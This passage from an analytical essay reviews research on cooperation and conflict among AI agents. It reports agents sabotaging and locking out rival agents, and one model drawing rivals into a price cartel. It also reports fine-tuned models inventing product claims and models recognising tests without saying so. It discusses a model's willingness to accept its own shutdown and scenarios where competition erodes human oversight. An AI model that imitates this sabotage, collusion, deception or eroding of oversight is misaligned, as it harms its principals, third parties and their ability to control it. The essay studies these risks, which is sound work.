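Suppose each agent scores 1 if the backend ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. Only one agent can score, but the goals are not strictly zero-sum, because if the fighting never stops, no version stays in place and everyone gets 0. A fair contest gives each agent a one-in-three chance, so even selfish agents have a reason to agree to one. An agent that reads its instructions literally gets 0 for standing down and calling a human, but doing so makes sense for an agent that considers what its user would want on learning of the clash. The models may therefore have differed more in how literally they took an instruction than in their kindness towards rivals. Anthropic suspects that it matters whether a model considers what the others know and want, and whether it has the judgement to stop and defer to a human.

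The results may mean that the situation starts a conflict and the model's disposition determines how it ends. But the experiment can't establish that the situation starts the conflict, because Anthropic changed only the model. All the models tested were also Claude models, so their shared readiness to fight could itself be a disposition from Anthropic's training.

### Changing the model and the odds together

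In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied both the incentives and the models. They ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models played each other and ten hand-written strategies. Mutual cooperators got 3 points each, mutual defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while the lone cooperator got 0. They prompted the models to maximise their total score and gave them the probability that the match would end after each round. This probability is 1 − δ, where δ is the continuation probability, the chance that the same agents meet again.

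A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, but loses 2 points in every later round if the opponent then defects for the rest of the match. If the match has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, about nine more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is roughly 18 points. With a 25 per cent chance it is 6 points, and with a 75 per cent chance only two thirds of a point. A player who wants points should therefore defect from the start in the shortest matches, and has good reason to cooperate with a reciprocating opponent in the others.

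| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour followed the incentives, unlike GPT-4o mini's. Some of the details are uncertain because each condition ran only once and both models are now old. When matches have a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, most moves are opening moves, so GPT-4o mini's rise to 96 per cent cooperation mainly reflects how often it starts by cooperating, before anyone has provoked it. The rise probably doesn't mean that the model grew kinder as matches got shorter. The tournament also removed low-scoring agents between phases, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases, leaving only about 120 moves to judge it by.

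Gemini's fall from cooperating in 10 per cent of moves to 2 per cent is harder to attribute to a change in opponents. Its opponents did change, as high-scoring agents multiplied between phases, but an opening move can't be a response to anything the opponent has done in the match. A model that cooperates in only 2 per cent of moves must nearly always open by defecting, and Gemini evidently didn't do that when it cooperated in 10 per cent.

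### Why design has no fixed share

Replacing GPT-4o mini with Gemini lowers cooperation by 2 points in the longest matches and by 94 points in the shortest. Because the effect depends so much on match length, it is impossible to say what percentage of the behaviour comes from the model. The following table uses invented numbers to show why.

| Invented cooperation rates | Mild situation | Harsh situation |
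|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 10% |

Suppose a company moves from model A in the mild situation to model B in the harsh one, and cooperation falls by 80 points. If the situation changes first, cooperation falls by 10 points at that step and by 70 when the model changes, so the model seems responsible for seven eighths of the fall. If the model changes first, cooperation falls by 10 points at that step and by 70 when the situation changes, so the model seems responsible for one eighth. Either change alone lowers cooperation by 10 points, and the other 60 points come from the combination.

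If model B cooperated 70 per cent of the time in the harsh situation, each change would lower cooperation by 10 points in either order, and we could reasonably say that each caused half of the fall. With the numbers in the table, averaging over the two orders still gives half for each, but that average doesn't describe any step the company could take. The shares also depend on what the experimenter chose to test. If the models are similar and the games are very different, the games will account for most of the variation, and vice versa. An experiment can measure how much behaviour would change if someone replaced one model, or one rule, and left everything else alone.

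This problem predates agents built on language models. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained small neural networks from scratch in two simple video games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Firing earns no reward itself. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired often, while those trained where apples were plentiful rarely did. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it.

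Leibo and colleagues then made the networks larger. The agents became more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. They suggest that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks had these opposite effects even though both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma when one tabulates the results of cooperating and defecting.

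In a more recent example from Anthropic's multi-agent report, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game in a shared codebase. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes accepted into the main code fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models handled larger groups better, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mostly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high share of their changes accepted while actually sharing files. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

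### Fifteen models and six games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes choices. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six simple two-player games. In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. In the main tests, each model chose for both sides, in effect playing against itself. On average, the models reached an outcome with the highest possible total payoff for the two sides in 61 per cent of cases.

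Some of those failures have causes other than selfishness. In the game Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. When the models could not talk beforehand, they matched in only 47 per cent of cases, at least partly because they failed to guess what the other side would do.

Three of the games are more informative about competition: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both.

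| Success rate | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all fifteen models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 lowers the success rate by 90 points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 5 in Chicken. Gemini 3 Flash seems uncooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but it tied for the best result in the stag hunt. A model's overall score therefore depends on how many stories the benchmark contains for each game. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set of stories, the overall rate moved by only about 1.6 points, so chance explains little of the spread.

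Wording also affects what models choose. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91 per cent of the time. This is close to the result from CoopEval, where every model always defected in one-shot dilemmas. It suggests that models differ mainly in how they interpret a story, and much less in whether they can work out which action has the higher payoff.

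Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had models play repeated dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, and report that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. They also multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or by 10. This doesn't change the best strategy for a player who simply maximises points, but the models' cooperation still varied with the stakes. Neither translation nor rescaling alters the incentives, so we can't treat every effect of a new prompt as an effect of incentives.

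New rules improved results overall, but the effect varied by model and game. Cobben and colleagues added text to the prompt describing one of five arrangements: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, side payments, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. The success rate across six models was 62 per cent without these additions, and it rose by 3 percentage points with contracts and by 31 with the mediator. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points and GPT-5 Mini only 4. In the game of Chicken, contracts and messages made results worse. Models often drove straight when they learned the other side would swerve, and crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

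A mediator's advice doesn't change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting still earns more. The mediator's large effect is therefore probably due in part to the models' readiness to follow advice. That readiness is one of the models' own tendencies, so an experiment that seems to change only the situation may also be measuring those tendencies.

### Goals, hardship and reputation

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave the same models different goals in the prompt. Five small open models act as agents in a simulated economy where generating text uses energy, and larger models use more for the same text. They earn energy by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. In the competitive setting, the prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy, and in the cooperative setting, to maximise the group's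 total. Each setting had five runs of 30 rounds.

With the competitive goal, no agent donated. With the cooperative goal, one agent spent 29 per cent of its turns donating, three others donated less often, and nearly all the donations went to the two largest models. When the experimenters stopped making larger models use extra energy, no agent ran out of energy, and donations stopped under the cooperative goal too. Neither the cooperative goal nor the hardship was enough on its own to make the agents donate.

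The donations didn't increase the group's energy. The agents kept reviving the two models that wasted the most energy, and none of the five earned more than it spent, whereas three did under the competitive goal. Judging by these figures, the agents that tried to maximise the group's energy probably ended up with less of it than the agents that looked after themselves.

In another version, agents could use a little energy to cancel a job so that nobody would earn anything from it. Only one agent did this, four times in all, and only under the competitive goal. The rarity of cancellations is weak evidence of restraint, because cancelling a job brings an agent no energy and would appeal only to an agent that wants to finish ahead of the others. In Anthropic's experiment, however, sabotage had an obvious use, because removing a rival's version of the backend let an agent install its own.

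Scarcity had mixed effects. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the larger models shut down sooner, but two of the small ones did better than before under the cooperative goal. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) raised the amount of food that 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed to stay alive. Completed trades rose from 11 or 12 to 29 at a medium food requirement, then fell to 8 at the highest. But at the highest requirement the game lasted 20 turns instead of 60, so the survivors had much less time to trade. Attacks made up roughly a tenth of all actions at both extremes. Since most settings ran only once, the rise and fall may also be partly due to chance.

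Perrault and Wilder tested whether reputation makes models more generous. In the private version of their simulated economy, a model's partner never learns what it chose, while in the public version, future partners can see its past decisions. When its decisions were public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to its partner's credits and more often gave up tasks it preferred, but it did not become more willing to accept its own shutdown for the partner's benefit. GLM 5.3 also became more generous, especially to models unlike itself. Claude Fable 5.1 barely changed because it already valued most partners' credits as highly as its own (w = 1, in the notation of the first section).

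Fable 5.1 did respond to other incentives. A third version of the prompt described the scenario as an evaluation that would run many times and be scored by the average number of credits a model obtained. Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other models, which is a sensible way to raise that average. Testing only the public version might have led to the conclusion that incentives don't affect Fable 5.1.

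Changing a single word in the prompt could affect whether Sol accepted shutdown. Sol was often willing to let itself be shut down if a "continuation" of itself would receive 10,000 credits, but it almost never accepted this when the prompt described the same kind of copy as a "fork".

Some of these changes may also be reactions to the test itself. GLM 5.3 referred to an evaluation, simulation or other artificial scenario in 19 per cent of its private answers and 27 per cent of its public ones. Even when the prompt said it was an evaluation, only 46 per cent of answers made such a reference, so models probably notice tests more often than they mention them. Cobben and colleagues searched models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognised the test and adapted to it, and found them in only 0.34 per cent of their sample. That low figure is less reassuring if models can notice a test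 without mentioning it.

### Does the situation start conflicts and disposition end them?

In several of these experiments, a model's disposition determined whether a conflict started. In the stories with a prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches, Gemini opened by defecting and GPT-4o mini by cooperating, although both had the same prompt and payoffs.

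The situation can also affect how a conflict ends. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had enough control over the shared server to lock each other out, and without it they could not have ended the conflict by force. They could also negotiate by leaving messages in the shared files. If Anthropic had removed either ability, the same models would presumably have produced a different mix of endings.

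A model's own tendencies may matter most when the situation leaves more than one reasonable option. Nearly every model made the right choice in stories where both sides' interests agreed, and most models defected when they were shown only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Models differed most in the stories that gave reasons both for and against cooperating. Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern. At first, each agent had a clear order and saw only that something was interfering with its work. Once it understood that the others had orders too, it could keep fighting, give up, negotiate or call a human, and the models differed in which they chose. However, this explanation was made after the results were known. Anthropic could test it by telling the agents about each other from the start and seeing whether the sabotage disappears.

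Mixing the models would also help. Three copies of one model are likely to have the same idea at about the same time, so an agent that offers a truce may find the others ready to accept. An agent running on Mythos 5 might do worse if it stood down when facing one running on Sonnet 4.6. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the success rate averaged 6 points lower than when models played copies of themselves, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

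Every model resorted to sabotage, but we can't infer from this how often agents would do so in normal use, because their instructions were contradictory. No outcome could satisfy all three instructions, and the agents learned of the contradiction only by encountering it. Most agents that share a codebase or a computing budget have goals that conflict only partly, and a company can often resolve a conflict by correcting its instructions.

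The stories in GT-HarmBench have the opposite weakness, because the model gives up nothing by cooperating and its answer has no consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most cooperative of the fifteen models tested. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was among the worst at settling the dispute over the backend, and had drawn its rivals into a price cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. These are different models, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a cooperative answer to a story is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over four hours with control of a shared server.

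## Would market competition undo a cooperative design?

Suppose developers learn to build agents that cooperate reliably. Market competition could still undo their work. A company that earns more with an agent that defects may switch to it, and a company that refuses may lose its customers to one that switched. The cooperative agent then stops selling, and its developer stops making it. This argument is hard to answer with better design because it applies even when the design works. Every buyer and developer could prefer a world of cooperative agents and still help bring about this outcome.

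### Selection in numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that in a large population, a share x of the agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random. A cooperator then earns 2x on average, and a defector earns 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Defectors therefore average 1 point more than cooperators, whatever the value of x.

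If principals copy agents in proportion to the points those agents earn, a share of x in one round becomes 2x²/(1 + x) in the next, because the average payoff in the population is 1 + x.

| Round | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 78% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.56 |
| 6 | 23% | 1.23 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 1.01 |

Each principal gains a point by replacing a cooperator with a defector, yet the average payoff falls by almost half. A different copying rule would change how fast the average falls, but any rule that favours higher earners would still lead to a decline.

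The cooperators' decline depends on agents meeting at random. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own type with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator then earns 2r + 2(1 − r)x, and a defector earns r + (1 − r)(1 + 2x), or 1 + 2(1 − r)x. The cooperators' lead is 2r − 1 whatever the value of x, so their share shrinks when r is below 1/2 and grows when it is above. The weight w that an agent puts on its partner's points had the same threshold, because cooperating lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the agent counts at least half of its partner's gain as its own, or if its partner is a fellow cooperator often enough.

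In a market, r is high when one company runs copies of the same model on both sides of a deal, or when agents choose partners by their record. In the second case, defectors gain by passing as cooperators, so r stays high only while agents can tell the two apart. Suitable rules can therefore make selection favour cooperation, and agents that reciprocate can make cooperation rise and fall in cycles instead of only declining.

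### Does selection favour selfish agents?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI development as a whole. He argues that competition between companies and between states may become a dominant influence on which AI systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish agents will outcompete the rest.

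Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. All three appear in the calculation above. In one round, the cooperators' share x changes by x(1 − x) times the difference in payoffs, divided by the average payoff. At x = 0.9, that is 0.09 × (−1)/1.9, a fall of nearly 5 percentage points. The term x(1 − x) measures variation, the difference in payoffs makes one type spread faster, and copying makes later agents resemble earlier ones. If everybody used the same model, x(1 − x) would be zero and selection would stop. Hendrycks expects many different agents, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them.

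His argument for selfishness is about side-constraints, the limits a user puts on how an agent may pursue its goal. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so would help it and go unnoticed. So it will generally do better, and companies that want to beat their rivals will adopt or copy it.

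But extra options can be a disadvantage if others know about them. A supplier may offer better terms to an agent it knows cannot lie. In the dilemma, an agent whose partners all cooperate with proven cooperators gets 2 if it can prove it is one, and 1 if it can't. Agents with weak constraints therefore win mainly where partners cannot observe them or have nobody else to deal with.

Another difficulty comes from one of Hendrycks's own examples, the history of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a monopoly, but users left it because it was slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Google's Chrome won them over with features such as pop-up blocking, and rivals then copied it. All of Lewontin's conditions held, and the more secure product spread. When those conditions hold, some designs will displace others, but which traits win depends on what buyers notice and care about. Users notice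 when a browser crashes, but a principal may never learn that its agent deceives other people, or may learn of it and approve. Selection by customers should therefore protect principals better than it protects anyone else. Even principals are exposed, though, because a product can be adopted merely for appearing useful, as Hendrycks points out.

The research group AI Impacts raises two objections to this family of arguments in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024). It knows of no case where such dynamics led to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and it thinks AI might also improve them. Rivals race hardest when they don't know who is ahead, for example, so better information about their positions could slow an arms race. The first objection is not very reassuring, because no economy has ever run without people. The second seems fair, though AI Impacts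 also describes how AI could intensify selection. Shoppers today don't pay enough attention to find the very lowest price, so companies can afford to treat their workers somewhat better than they otherwise could. AI tools that compare every offer would make that harder. Companies whose agents are slightly more honest and slightly more expensive than their competitors' could face the same pressure.

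### When audiences choose the winner

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested on a small scale whether selecting for success makes models less honest. They used two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learnt to predict the audience's comments.

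The researchers trained the model on 1,024 items per task and tested it on different items. GPT-4o compared the resulting messages with their sources and flagged misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The figures below are for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent means the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before | After |
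|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't name the material, but the trained model claimed that the case was silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

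The paper's headline figures make the trade-off between competitive success and safety look worse than it was. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. For elections, the gain in votes is Llama's, while the increases in disinformation and populism are Qwen's.

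Deception also did not always accompany success. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more customers, while Llama's posts got more engagement with less disinformation. Some of the increase in deception may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what the audience liked. Training a copy of each model on the versions the audience rejected would help distinguish the two causes.

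The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the advantage a company would lose by being honest. After training, Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6 per cent of its pitches. If all of those pitches won, and honest replacements would win only half the time, replacing them would reduce the 5.9-point gain by 1.3 points. For Qwen's posts, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 2.4 points out of 7.5. A company could therefore stay honest and keep most of the advantage, provided that GPT-4o caught most of the deception and that the company actually runs such a check. The calculation leaves out exaggeration that falls short of a false claim, such as praise for "high-quality materials".

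People also seem to respond to the trained pitches. In a separate test, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the simulated audience saw each message only once and faced no consequences. In a real market, a customer who receives a case made of the wrong material can return it, leave a bad review or sue. These corrections are weaker for campaign statements and social media posts, where the reader may never discover the error and the harm falls mostly on other people. El and Zou argue that the public usually bears this harm, while the company deploying the model pays only if a court finds it liable.

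### Roles that anyone can fill

An experiment of this kind changes one model at a time. The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a more general argument, which implies that it hardly matters which model or company gives way to competition first. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up with the others. Changing the whole group's plan may be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone.

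His main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Software companies start selling an assistant that can manage a business. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and trade fastest, so they trade more and more with each other, in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, until they need nothing from other companies. They also sell people an abundance of cheap goods. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it, and courts find no harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

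Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the fast-growing companies, and the others follow or lose influence. The story ends the same way each time. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, which corrects deviations. If one company keeps its human managers, a faster company takes over its share of the work.

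If he is right, making each agent care about people is not enough, and could even be harder than changing the structure they all operate in. He recommends doing both. He also accepts that some processes of this type are beneficial. One example might be a market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, and industries have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards.

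A story can't establish how likely its events are. Critch changes who does what between versions of his story and shows that the ending doesn't depend on those details, but every version includes the same competitive pressure and the same failure by governments to contain it. Critch and his critics went on to dispute whether that pressure and that failure would persist if the agents served their owners well.

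### Would aligned agents avoid it?

In the discussion of the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the companies' owners do so badly. An agent is aligned with its principal if it tries to do what the principal wants. An aligned company could automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as any other, and still hand over the proceeds when its shareholders ask. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it works to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story are misaligned and that the remedy is to align each one.

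He added that looking after people costs little compared with what an automated economy could produce. If one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their income and everyone else reinvests 99 per cent, he estimated that the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is even smaller under the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested. The owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only 31 per cent, and selection against them is too slow to matter much.

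Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the systems in the stories were failing their own users. She argued that if each principal had an aligned agent, the agents could work out how to cooperate. Even an uncooperative agent would have reason to rewrite itself to cooperate if it thought the others might do the same.

Suppose that in the dilemma, a rewritten agent cooperates only with other rewritten agents, which it can recognise with certainty. It gets 2 from them and 1 from everybody else. An agent that doesn't rewrite itself gets 1 from everybody, so rewriting raises its average score if there is any chance of meeting a rewritten partner. Now suppose that a share q of the agents have rewritten themselves and a share f successfully pretend to have done so. The rewritten agent gets 2 from the first group, 0 from the second and 1 from the rest, which averages 1 + q − f.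 Rewriting then helps an agent only if the genuine cooperators outnumber the undetected fakes. A fake does better still, because it gets 3 from every genuine cooperator it meets. Kosoy's argument therefore holds only if agents can check each other's design or make commitments that they can't secretly break.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Christiano's argument treats agents as either aligned or misaligned, whereas Critch expects agents to serve their owners imperfectly and companies to accept a little less alignment at each step to keep up. He compared this to multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, which gives a result that is practically zero. The comparison holds only if small losses compound without anyone correcting them. A board that regularly reviews its automated chief executive's actions can reverse some of the losses.

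Critch expects boards to give up those reviews. In his example, a board meets with its automated chief executive to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system warns that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit, and antitrust law makes such agreements harder. Each system does what its board asks, yet all the boards end up with a result they didn't want, which Critch calls a failure of bargaining.

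Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the dispute is therefore about the definition of alignment, because Critch calls a system mostly aligned when it drifts only with its board's permission. They also disagree about how much human control would slow growth. If two companies start at the same size, and the one without reviews grows by 10 per cent a month while the one with reviews grows by 9 per cent, the faster company will be about 1.7 times as large after five years. If reviews halve the growth rate to 5 per cent, it will be about 16 times as large. Christiano's calculation about savings concerns human consumption, which could easily be a tiny share of output. Waiting for people to make decisions could slow growth much more when competitors' machines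 decide in seconds.

Christiano also pointed out that the story did not explain why the automated companies would cooperate with each other better than their owners do. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business, so selection should remove it. Critch answered that companies would keep the subsystems that were good at making deals, and that such systems could bargain more easily over production than over human values, which are harder to specify. He did not give the concrete example of such cooperation that Christiano had asked for. Without one, it is easier to believe that competition weakens human control than that the machines come to act together as a group.

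Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought that governments could stop the process. He estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce about two fifths of the world's output, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. If aligned AI advisers told their leaders that they were all about to die, those leaders would have the motive and the power to regulate companies and bargain with each other. He therefore thought that aligning each agent reasonably well with its principal would eliminate most of the risk. Critch still put the chance that competition between rival cultures would lead to human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

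Critch's argument holds only if dropping human control gains a lot of speed, and if owners and governments fail to agree on a limit before they lose the ability to impose one. Christiano's requires agents that remain answerable to their owners even when nobody is checking, and keeping them that way must take few resources. Kosoy's requires agents that can design and verify cooperation before competition has done its damage. Shulman's requires the leading states to stay ahead of small companies and countries that won't follow the rules. These premises are about different things, so evidence of progress on alignment would support Christiano's argument without refuting Critch's claim about bargaining.

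### Can developers hold out?

The arguments of Critch's critics depend on agents being well aligned, but the developers who build those agents also face competition. The Vending-Bench episode is weak evidence that a developer can resist this pressure. Anthropic dropped the business training behind some of the dishonesty and accepted a model that earned less, though Opus 5 later returned to similar conduct. The episode doesn't show how long a developer could accept weaker results if customers were leaving.

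In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a related choice, in which firms divide limited resources between developing AI quickly and making it safe. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

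A made-up example shows how that can be rational. Suppose three firms are racing, with a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 100, whether or not it raced. If a fourth firm joins, it raises the chance to 21 per cent and gains a share of the prize worth 3 on average. Its expected payoff is −20 if it stays out and −18 if it joins, so it joins, although it would be better off if nobody raced.

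*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this logic, a race to AGI in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when a firm compares its options, so even an enormous potential disaster doesn't restrain the race. In the example above, the disaster would cancel out if the fourth firm added nothing to the risk. Since it adds one percentage point, a catastrophe that meant a loss of more than 300 for each firm would keep it out. The size of the disaster can therefore deter a firm only if the firm believes its own decision affects the risk.

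This may also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a news article about the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms may sincerely want common rules because these would relieve the pressure on each of them. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can also lead its competitors to slow down. In a market with few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk.

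Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a single firm's restraint. The paper models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline case, competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

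These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a year of research at the baseline rate cuts all later danger by 64 per cent. This estimate of the benefit of delay assumes that safety research adds the same amount of knowledge each month whether the available AI systems are weak or strong. If researchers can learn little about advanced systems until they have them, waiting would reduce the danger by less than the model implies.

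Gan's estimate of how much competition contributes also needs care. Laboratories in the model race because they prefer earlier profits, ignore the danger they impose on the others, and want to beat their rivals to the prize. Gan assumes that they spend half of their computing power on research and sets the pull of the prize to produce that result, so the model can't test whether rivalry is really that strong. Removing the prize contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the initial risk is 25 per cent instead of 75. The contest's share depends on the order of removal and the starting conditions, and the same difficulty prevented us from assigning a fixed share of agents' behaviour to their design.

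Developers also make the argument from competition. Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the objection that a laboratory that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan thinks the accord may reduce risk by increasing safety work, but expects that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. In the model, if every laboratory had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

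None of these models includes agents that deal with each other, but the pressure they describe probably applies to cooperative design too. A developer that uses time and computing power to make its agents honest towards strangers has less left for beating its rivals. It also has less reason to fear neglecting this work than causing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would harm the developer too, while a deceptive sales agent mostly harms the people it deceives. Lawsuits and lost customers can shift some of those losses back to the developer if somebody discovers the deception and can trace it to the agent.

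## When is cooperation stable, and what breaks it?

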